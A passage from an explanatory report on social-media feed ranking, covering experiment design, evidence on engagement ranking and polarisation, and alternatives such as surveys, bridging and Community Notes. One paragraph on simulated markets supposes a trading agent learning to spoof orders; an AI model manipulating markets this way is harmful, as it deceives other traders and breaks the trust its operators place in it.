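where m is the number of people in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between members' outcomes. With clusters of 100 and a correlation of only 0.02, the experiment needs about three times as many people. It also works only as far as communities are separate, and a popular creator may have followers in all of them.

Separating the test and control groups is even harder in a market. Everyone who trades a share on an exchange faces the same orders, so an agent's behaviour directly affects the intended control group. A firm could assign its old and new agents to different shares or different days, but other traders move between shares and remember the previous day, so one agent's effects could still reach the other's group.

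### Tests from outside

Researchers without a platform's cooperation can use a browser extension that intercepts posts and reranks them before they appear. This allows a randomised experiment, but only on people who agree to install the extension, and it doesn't change what they see on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, which helps keep the comparison fair, but the remaining sample is smaller and perhaps unusual. An extension also can't show what would happen if creators responded to the new ranking, because too few people have it for creators to notice.

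An observational audit leaves the feed unchanged. Auditors may create accounts, record what the feed shows them and compare it with a chronological list. This is good evidence of what a ranking promotes but poor evidence of how it affects people, because heavy and light users differ in other ways too. Statistical adjustments don't reliably correct for these differences. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service, in which a range of observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-run effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

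Market auditors also have difficulty establishing motives and causes. Order records can show that a firm placed and cancelled many large orders, but market makers also cancel orders for innocent reasons, such as a change in price. An auditor with access to the software can experiment, for instance by forcing one pricing agent to undercut the others and checking whether they punish it.

### How large a test must be

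Changing a feed is likely to have small effects on attitudes, and small effects need large samples. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Stray and colleagues estimated that their rankings reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 17,400 people per group, and an effect half as large would take four times as many.

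Surveying people before the experiment greatly reduces the number needed, because researchers can then adjust for differences that already existed. It multiplies the required number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between a person's earlier and later answers. At r = 0.9, the test needs about 3,300 people per group, and at r = 0.7 about 8,900. These figures count only people who answer the final survey, so if only 40% of recruits do, getting 3,300 answers requires about 8,250 recruits. Platforms have more than enough users, but their engagement records don't include attitudes, so they also have to run surveys.

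Testing many outcomes creates the opposite risk of false positives. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) registered ten primary outcomes before the experiment began. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 40%. Testing each outcome separately for five rankings would raise it to 92%. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so ten outcomes would require a p-value below 0.005. The experiment's overall result for polarisation, with a p-value of about 0.02, wouldn't meet that standard. The correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes are related, but an isolated result just under 5% should still carry less weight when it is one of ten outcomes tested.

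### Why "no significant loss" is not "no loss"

A small enough test will find no statistically significant loss of capability from almost any change. To support a claim that a change doesn't reduce capability, researchers need a non-inferiority test. They decide in advance on the largest loss they would accept (the margin), then check whether the data rule out a larger loss.

Stray and colleagues' data on time spent show why this matters. Across the three platforms combined, the alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.186 minutes a day, with a standard error of 0.108. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.40 minutes to a gain of 0.03, so the loss isn't significant at the 5% level. But people spent only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the desktop browser, so the interval includes losses of up to nearly 5%. The rankings would just pass a non-inferiority test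 with a margin of 5% but fail one with a margin of 2%.

A generous margin can hide a real loss, so *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends also testing whether the metric got worse. Both tests can come out positive. If the margin is 1% and a very large experiment puts the loss at between 0.2% and 0.4%, the change passes the margin test even though it made the metric worse.

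Trading profits are often too erratic for either test. Suppose a firm runs its old and new agents side by side, and the yearly difference between their returns has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Detecting an average loss of one point with 80% power would take (2.8 × 10)² = 784 years. For a market maker that earns a tiny amount on each of thousands of trades a day, the standard deviation might be nearer one point, and the test would take about eight years.

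### Simulated markets and simulated users

A simulator can supply those years in an afternoon, and nobody loses money if the agent misbehaves. The simplest kind replays historical prices and orders, but it is of little use for studying spoofing because the recorded traders can't respond to the agent. Agent-based simulators instead use artificial traders who follow rules, and those rules determine whether spoofing is profitable. An agent may learn to fake a large buy order if the artificial traders treat one as a sign of demand, but it gains nothing by doing so if they ignore waiting orders.

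Developers can check a simulator by comparing its output with real markets, where, for instance, very large price moves are more common than a bell curve predicts. *Get Real* (2019) proposed realism metrics for simulated limit order books, the lists of orders waiting to trade on an exchange. A good match is necessary but not sufficient, because many different sets of rules can produce similar price patterns on an ordinary day but different reactions to a manipulator. A simulation is therefore best at showing that something can happen. To argue that a new reward would reduce harm in practice, a researcher would want the result to hold across simulators with different assumptions about the other traders.

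Feeds have a newer equivalent, in which language models play the users. These simulated users are cheap to run and can write plausible comments, but they may be easier to please than real people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that in a widely used test of software assistants, the simulated customer can't decline the goal. It also cites a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people, which found that the simulators were "excessively cooperative" and that this inflated the assistants' success rates. The comparison used conversations with assistants, so the size of the error may not carry over to feeds. But a platform can't learn anything about retention from simulated users that never get bored and close the app.

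*Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (2026) proposes giving people and simulated users the same task, such as choosing from a fixed list of recommendations, and comparing their choices. It treats a single comparison as a way to find faults, not as statistical validation. Even a close match would be little evidence that simulated users polarise as people do, since choosing from a list for a few minutes is very different from changing one's mind about political opponents over six months.

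## Whether engagement ranking causes the harm attributed to it

The first premise for social feeds is that ranking by engagement causes some of the political hostility, misinformation and compulsive use that critics blame on it. Researchers have good evidence that it shows people more angry and partisan posts. They have much weaker evidence that those posts change lasting attitudes, and few experiments separate the effect of the engagement objective from the effect of using any ranking algorithm.

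### Which posts engagement ranking promotes

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two timelines for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the user, and the other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered survey questions about each tweet, with the tweets shown in random order.

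Tweets from the engagement timeline expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 in each case. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75. Reading the engagement timeline left people feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). The ranking raised every emotion the researchers asked about, including happiness. They had expected it to make people happier and less angry, since platforms want users to come back.

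People may see angry posts because they follow angry accounts, rather than because of the ranking. Research on YouTube, reviewed by Milli and colleagues, found that viewers often reached extreme videos through links on other sites or channels they subscribed to, although many people had suspected the recommender. The chronological timeline controls for people's choice of accounts because it shows what they would see from that choice alone.

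It is also possible that people want angrier tweets than those accounts post on average, in which case the ranking gives them what they would have chosen. Milli and colleagues therefore asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, people slightly preferred the engagement timeline (by 0.06), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological one (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted. Survey answers can also mislead, because some people may ask for civil posts to make a good impression.

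*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in people's values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X and recorded how much each cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these people followed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

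Users' own values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that X's ranking amplified. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the reason. When people liked or reposted something, its values tended to match their own. When they replied, the match was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with posts they dislike could therefore train the ranker to show them more such posts. X's former head of product says the company has since changed its reply signal, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately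 impacts Democrats*.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on very little data. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

The −0.15 figure also measures each person's values against the average tilt of X's ranking, not the tilt of that person's own feed. On average, the ranking favoured posts that expressed conformity, security and tradition over posts that expressed caring. This tilt conflicted with Democrats' values (−0.23) much more than with Republicans' (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from a general lean in what X promoted rather than from angry replies.

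### Whether it changes political attitudes

A tweet that makes people feel worse about the other party right away may not change how they feel about that party a month later. Academics worked with Meta to run the largest experiments on lasting attitudes, using Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. One experiment replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Those users used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) treat this result as a puzzle in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

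Two related experiments had similar results. One, described in a Niskanen Center interview with the political scientist Andy Guess, reduced the number of reshared posts. Reshares spread political news but did not detectably change opinions. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, involved 23,377 American adults. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers showed some of them fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. They measured attitudes after the election, while the change was still in force, and again found no effect.

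A later dispute concerned whether Meta's feeds were in their normal state during these experiments. If a platform suppresses false or inflammatory posts around an election, its ranked feed becomes milder than usual, so even a fair comparison with a chronological feed would reveal little about ordinary months. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can change its algorithm during almost any study, including theirs, without the researchers knowing.

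Gauthier and colleagues offer a different explanation for the null results. The chronological-feed experiment on Meta's platforms switched ranking off for people who had used it for years, so ranking might already have had its effect. They could test the switch in both directions on X, where users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

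| Outcome (effect in standard deviations) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25% of those switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who were switched were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

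Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any of this, and the test was not too small to detect a reversal. The group was three times as large, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on political views, roughly −0.03 to +0.06, excludes a drop of 0.12.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. Participants who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would stay in their feeds if they later went back to chronological order. By the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points more common in these participants' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

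Ranking influences which accounts people choose to follow, which weakens the objection that feeds merely reflect those choices. It also means that a chronological feed, when used as a baseline, already includes some of ranking's effects. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter's ranking may already have shaped the follow lists behind their chronological timelines, so they may have underestimated its total effect.

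However, the explanation is not proven, because the experiment randomised which feed people moved to but not which one they started on. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but nobody could adjust for a trait such as wanting control over what one reads, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one.

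X's algorithm changed people's opinions but didn't measurably increase affective polarisation, meaning hostility to the other party. The polarisation result is harder to reconcile with the usual criticism of engagement ranking. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect over seven weeks, but they can't clearly rule out one of about 0.03 standard deviations, the size of the reduction Stray and colleagues estimated. Gauthier and colleagues also note that attitudes to the parties tend to be rigid, though they cite a reranking experiment on X that did shift them.

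### Whether the objective is responsible

A chronological feed removes the ranking algorithm, so comparing it with a ranked feed doesn't test one objective against another. In 2023, X's algorithm added posts from accounts people didn't follow and hid some posts by accounts they did follow. It also reduced the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%. Any of these changes might have affected opinions, and an algorithm with a different objective might have made some of them too. A chronological feed also has its own bias, because it gives the most space to the accounts that post most often.

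Experiments in which people leave a platform isolate the effect of ranking even less well. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. But deactivation removes friends' posts and arguments in the comments along with the ranking, so the experiment can't show what a different ranking would do.

A better test keeps the pool of posts the same and changes only how the software scores them. Milli and colleagues did this on a small scale. They scored the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one Twitter had chosen by predicted engagement.

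But the improvement came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common as before. People felt no better about the other party than they did after the engagement timeline. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between tweets that readers wanted equally, hostile content fell sharply without the shift towards the reader's own side. They caution that Twitter's engagement ranking had supplied about half of the pool of tweets, which may have left few civil ones from opponents to choose from.

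*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describes a longer experiment, lasting eight weeks, on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create their own feeds. The researchers estimated which posts each person was most likely to engage with, then ordered posts by rules that depended on the person's group. Participants had to log in twice a day and post or react at least three times a week.

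According to a summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* studied 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans between September and December 2024. One group had an engagement-based feed, another had a chronological feed, and a third had a feed that gave less weight to extreme political users. Engagement ranking raised toxic content by 13–17% compared with chronological order. It also increased moral outrage by nearly 80% after the election, aftigure that Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for social media* reports too.

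The third feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed. This is stronger evidence that the objective matters than any comparison with a chronological feed. However, the third feed differed from the engagement feed in several ways, including filters for toxic posts and for people who post constantly.

The effects on attitudes were much smaller. After the election, people with the engagement feed thought partisans disliked each other more, by about 3.5 to 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers detected no significant rise in participants' own political sectarianism, a measure of how alien, dislikeable and immoral they found the other party. Their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control didn't become detectably more extreme either. The feed with less weight on extreme users did not significantly reduce perceived hostility.

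### What people learn to post

All of these experiments take the supply of posts as given. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes that supply over time, because it gives some messages more attention and the people who post learn what spreads. On this view, ranking could do serious damage even if no single reader's opinions changed much in a three-month experiment.

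An ordinary randomised experiment can't detect the effect of engagement ranking on what people write, because both groups see posts from the same supply. Suppose engagement ranking has led writers to make 15% of all posts hostile instead of 10%, and that a ranked feed shows people 20% hostile posts while a chronological feed shows 15%. The experiment would find a difference of 5 percentage points. The full effect would be 10 points, because without engagement ranking everyone would have seen 10%.

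The argument is sound, but it needs evidence that writers respond in this way and that the response is large. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a formal model in which users' behaviour affects what the ranking makes visible, which then affects their behaviour. In this model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. The model shows how a feedback loop could work, but not how strong it is on a real platform.

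*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* comes closer to showing that engagement ranking causes harm. It reports four experiments on a simulated social network with 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking filled participants' feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured their own side, and they came to overestimate how normal such posts were. Those who overestimated this more also intended to write more such posts themselves. This supports one step in Clementson's argument, but participants may not act on intentions they report in a simulation. Those who already wanted to write such posts may also have been quicker to think them normal.

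In the Bluesky experiment, which observed real behaviour, the engagement feed did not significantly change how much participants engaged with moral, emotional or toxic content. The data ruled out large effects but not small ones. But this isn't a good test of Clementson's argument, because changing 2,000 people's feeds is not enough to change the audience a writer can expect. A direct test would randomly vary how much reach writers get for different kinds of post, then track what they write over the following months.

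If engagement ranking has a large effect on what people write, short experiments would understate its harm. But that effect would not be a reason to assume that another objective would lead writers to develop better habits.

### Compulsive use and well-being

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm raised engagement but had no significant effect on life satisfaction. Higher engagement alone isn't evidence of compulsive use. The Bluesky experiment required participants to log in every day, so it can't show whether engagement ranking makes people return more often than they would like.

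The result on life satisfaction is also weak evidence about teenagers. The average participant in the X experiment was about 50, and Milli et al. and the Facebook researchers recruited only adults. Engagement ranking could harm a small group of younger or heavier users without measurably changing adults' overall satisfaction.

Some evidence suggests that recommending what people are drawn to leaves them less satisfied afterwards. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt that their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a forward-looking self. The experiment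 varied the recommender's objective, so it gives more direct evidence about the objective's effects than a comparison with a chronological feed does.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a related gap among young adults, who clearly distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. But wanting a different feed doesn't show that the present one is harmful. To test for compulsive use, researchers could randomly assign people to feeds with different objectives and compare how often they wished they had stopped sooner. To learn about teenagers' well-being, researchers would have to run the experiment with teenagers and follow them long enough to detect changes in sleep or mood.

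## Objectives proposed in place of engagement

Researchers and platforms have proposed five main kinds of objective to replace or supplement engagement in the ranking score. These objectives are what people say they want, how much they gain from a service over months, approval from people on opposing sides, a social value such as respect for democracy, and an editor's idea of a good selection of news. Each needs different data and fails in different ways.

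A common worry is that a feed with less anger would also contain less accurate information. Suppose someone posts an angry but accurate report that a governor steered a road contract to her brother's firm. Engagement ranking would probably show the post widely because people would argue under it, while an objective that showed it to few people would protect the governor.

### What people say they want

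Meta's "worth your time" question is one example of a survey signal, and "Do you want to see more posts like this?" is another. A platform asks about a small random sample of posts, and a model predicts the missing answers from the post, the viewer and the viewer's past behaviour. The ranking score becomes

S = Σ wₖ pₖ + v q

where q is the predicted answer and v is its weight. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said they already used such surveys.

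Surveys can sample users at random, so a quiet user is as likely as anyone else to be asked. Likes and replies come mostly from a small fraction of users, and organised groups can inflate them. Survey answers can also clarify why someone clicked on or liked a post. For example, someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards show may care about the singer, the show or the dress.

The weak point of this approach is predicting people's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, and one post's predicted answer is one standard deviation above average while another's is one standard deviation below, the first post would get the better actual answer only about 61% of the time. The prediction is therefore a poor guide to any single post, but errors partly cancel over hundreds of posts, so the feed may still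 improve on average. Prediction also works better for some subjects than others, so a platform may need extra answers about politics.

Answers also depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" On five-point scales, people rarely chose anything below 4, which may be why YouTube once offered answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also test wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a demotion it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

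The governor report could score well or badly depending on the survey question. Many readers who were glad to learn about the contract would still say no to "more posts like this", and readers in Milli and colleagues' study preferred the less angry timeline for political tweets. The report would score better on "Is this informative?", as long as the governor's supporters answered honestly. Despite these problems, Cunningham and colleagues consider wider use of surveys about individual posts one of the two most promising near-term strategies, along with better measures of quality. But their conclusion that such questions can raise retention rests on what several platforms told them, not on clear public evidence.

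### Looking beyond the next click

Another approach still relies on behaviour but counts what happens later. In its simplest form, an item's score is

chance of use × (value now + expected later value)

In a hypothetical example, podcast A has a 10% chance of being played, and 5% of people who try it become regular listeners who play 20 more episodes. Podcast B has a 6% chance of being played, but 20% of people who try it become regulars who also play 20 more. Ranking by the chance of an immediate play puts A first. A long-run objective that counts every episode equally puts B first, because A's expected number of plays is 0.10 × (1 + 0.05 × 20) = 0.20 and B's is 0.06 × (1 + 0.20 × 20) = 0.30.

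*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes an objective for podcast recommendations that rewards lasting listening habits. Spotify tested it on tens of millions of users and now uses it in several parts of its app. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that learns how to turn short-term predictions into a set of recommendations that maximises long-term satisfaction, replacing the tuning of a hand-built formula. This addresses the difficulty of choosing weights by judgement, but someone still has to define satisfaction.

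Facebook has also tried to count effects on people other than the viewer. If Ann's response encourages Bob to post more, Bob's other friends benefit. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) describes a model that Facebook deployed in its feed to credit posts for this kind of encouragement. The model accounts for some of the effects that the ordinary ranking score leaves out, but it would give the same credit for encouraging abusive posts unless the measure of value excluded abuse.

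The gains in published tests are small. Pinterest trained a model to predict whether people would come back to items they had seen, and tested it for two months in 2025 on about 12 million users per group. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports increases of 0.67% and 0.36% in seven-day retention on a Chinese video service, after the service's designers took account of videos that people clicked on but watched more briefly than usual. A large company would value such gains, but they show only that people came back more.

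In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits were a better sign of satisfaction than session length, but people may come back out of habit. Optimizing over a longer period also strengthens the recommender's incentive to change people's tastes, as it did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

A long-run objective puts the governor report at a disadvantage because people need to read it only once, not because of its tone. An objective that rewards habits would favour a commentator who is angry every morning over a witness who posts a single important document.

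### Approval from both sides

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the goal of bridging as more mutual understanding and trust across divides. The simplest way to rank for this is to favor posts that people who normally disagree both approve of. For example, a system might rank the report about the governor against a post about plans for a park, for an audience split equally between two sides.

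| Post | Approval among her opponents | Approval among her supporters | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor report | 80% | 10% | 45% | 0.08 |
| Park plans | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 0.18 |

The report has the higher average approval, but multiplying the two rates ranks the park first, because a very low rate on either side makes the product small.

To calculate this, a platform has to know which side people are on. It can infer this from whose posts they like, without asking how they vote. Polis, a tool that Taiwan has used for public consultations, records each vote on a comment as +1 for agree, −1 for disagree or 0 for pass, then sorts people with similar votes into two to five groups. Finding the divisions that matter is harder. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that librarians and people who like fishing also approve of different posts, but no one needs to reconcile them.

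Some evidence suggests that approval from a mixed audience is a sign of quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, in which comments that drew engagement from across the political spectrum tended to be much better than those that drew it from one side. At the time, commenters had no reason to aim for mixed approval. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that if a platform rewarded curiosity and compassion, people could game it with sarcastic versions of both. It also warns that bridging could favour bland posts and conflict with dissent and protest.

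The table supports the last warning. Bridging ranks the governor report low because her supporters dislike it, whether or not it is true. A report about a company that neither side defends might score 70% and 65% with the two sides, for a product of 0.46, and rank first. Bridging therefore gives the most protection to wrongdoers with loyal followers.

Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is meant to make conflict more constructive, not to remove it. A calmer report of the same facts might win over some of the governor's supporters, and the feed would then promote it. A finalist team in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a contest to design alternative feed rankings, planned to find civic posts that attract one-sided engagement and replace them with similar posts it expected to bridge divides. This would keep the subject in the feed, but only if someone has written a version the governor's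 supporters can accept.

### How Community Notes chooses a correction

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X, which began on Twitter under the name Birdwatch. It doesn't rank posts. Volunteers write notes that correct a post or add context, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm selects the notes that everyone will see. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who all worked at Twitter, set out the original design. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

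rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the baseline, or how readily people rate notes helpful in general.
- iᵤ is the rater's intercept, which is high for a lenient rater.
- iₙ is the note's intercept, or how helpful people find it apart from their viewpoints.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash.

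Nobody tells the software who is on the left or right. It learns the factors from the pattern of ratings.

Suppose the baseline is 0.3, no rater is especially lenient, and raters have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. Note X has an intercept of 0.15 and a factor of 0.45, so raters with viewpoint +1 give it 0.90 and the others give it 0. Note Y has an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of 0.05, so the same two groups give it 0.80 and 0.70. If nine of X's ten raters share its viewpoint, its average rating is 0.81, while Y averages 0.75 from an evenly split group. X has the higher average, but the algorithm displays only Y because it requires an intercept of at least 0.40.

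The software finds these numbers by minimising its prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03), so explaining a rating by viewpoint adds less penalty than explaining it by helpfulness. As a result, a note gets a high intercept only when people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. The full procedure has four steps.

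1. Drop raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.
2. Fit the formula and give each note a provisional label. An intercept of 0.40 or more means "helpful", −0.08 or less means "not helpful", and anything between means "needs more ratings".
3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched these labels less than 66% of the time, along with note writers who have a poor record.
4. Fit the formula again without them and display the notes that reach 0.40.

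The third step removed about half of all raters. It keeps out vandals, but it can also exclude someone who often disagrees with the consensus and is right.

In a Twitter survey in April 2022, people who saw a selected note were 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier survey had found a 41% reduction, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a simple supermajority. But Twitter had used that survey to pick the algorithm, which tends to inflate the result for the one picked. The 26% figure is therefore more reliable, although some of the drop from 41% may have come from including notes that scored too low for display.

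Most notes are never shown, so they can't help readers. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), which covers 237,677 posts, found that X displayed 10.1% of notes. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) puts the share at 11.3%. Among roughly 30,000 notes on health posts in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), 87.9% never received enough votes for a verdict.

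The notes that do appear are slow. In the study of 237,677 posts, the median time from post to displayed note was 18.1 hours. For health posts, the first note took a median of 10.4 hours and the verdict another 7.2. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that the delay was much longer than a tweet's typical half-life, the time it takes to receive half its engagement.

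A community note greatly reduces engagement with a post, but only after it is attached. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that later reposts fall by 46.1%, likes by 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5%. If a post already has 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, cutting the rest by 46% reduces its total by about 9%. If one in ten such posts gets a visible note, total reposts across all of them fall by less than 1%.

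Notes may also lead authors to delete their posts. Authors deleted 15.8% of posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display, compared with 8.6% of posts whose notes scored just below it. The notes in the two groups were probably similar in quality, so the display of notes is a likely reason for the difference.

A truthful report about the governor needs no note, but if she falsely denies it, a note correcting her needs good ratings from people who share her supporters' viewpoint, and it may never get them. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) defends this requirement by arguing that a correction has to persuade the people who believe the false claim, and that bridging directly measures whether they found it useful. Twitter's surveys partly support this, since the selected notes worked about equally well on members of both parties. The argument is weaker for undecided readers, who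 might have learned from the blocked note even though committed supporters would have rejected it.

### Social values as ranking terms

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scale that political scientists use to measure people's anti-democratic attitudes. The scale has eight parts, including dislike of opponents, support for political violence and distrust of people in general. Jia and colleagues rewrote each part as instructions for rating how strongly a post would promote that attitude, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). The eight ratings add up to a total D between 8 and 24. A platform could subtract a multiple of D from its ranking score, but Jia and colleagues tested ordering posts by D alone.

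Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then rated 200 of them using the same instructions. GPT-4's total scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the researchers' totals. On the separate parts of the score, GPT-4 matched the human rating 81.5% of the time on average, but people had given a 1 in about 79% of cases, so a program that always answered 1 would have done nearly as well. The total score is therefore more trustworthy than the scores for some of the parts.

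In March 2023, researchers randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to different feeds of 60 political posts, or to no feed, then measured their hostility to the other party on a 100-point scale.

| Condition | Hostility compared with the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts moved down | −5.0 points |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Chronological order | −4.8 |
| No feed | −8.1 |

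A second experiment, with 558 people and GPT-4's ratings, found a drop of 5.5 points. So the new objective did better than engagement ranking but no better than chronological order, which needs no language model. Jia and colleagues reply that platforms may prefer to keep some control over what they show. The effect would also be smaller on a normal feed, because these posts were all political, and the researchers cite an estimate that only 2% of Facebook posts are. They measured hostility immediately after people read the posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea on live X feeds for ten days.

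This objective works badly for the governor report. Under the rating instructions, "emotion or exaggeration" is enough to raise a post from 1 to 2 both for dislike of opponents and for support of undemocratic practices, even if the post supports no such practices. Regardless of accuracy, a furious report would therefore score at least 10 where a calm version might score 8, and calling the governor's party a name would add another point.

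Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger at injustice can be appropriate, and recommend balancing several values. For this report, those values would have to include accuracy. Some platforms have measures close to accuracy, such as YouTube's prediction of whether a video is "authoritative". Those measures would help a newspaper that broke the story more than an unknown clerk who posted the contract.

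Another option is to let each user choose the values. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had a language model label each post from 0 to 6 on the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues also used. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score is

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where v is the label and w is the weight. Suppose the governor report gets a 5 for lawfulness and a joke gets a 4 for pleasure. For a user who sets lawfulness to 1 and pleasure to 0.5, the report wins by 5 to 2. For one who sets lawfulness to 0 and pleasure to 1, the joke wins by 4 to 0. The report can still disappear from a feed, but the reader is the one who has buried it.

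To test whether people could tell the difference, the researchers showed 141 X users two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the user held strongly. Users picked out the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate ranged from 100% for protecting nature to 47% for avoiding upsetting others, and a second experiment found that recognition became harder when users combined several values. This is good evidence that the formula does what users ask of it, but it doesn't show that they are better off with the resulting feed.

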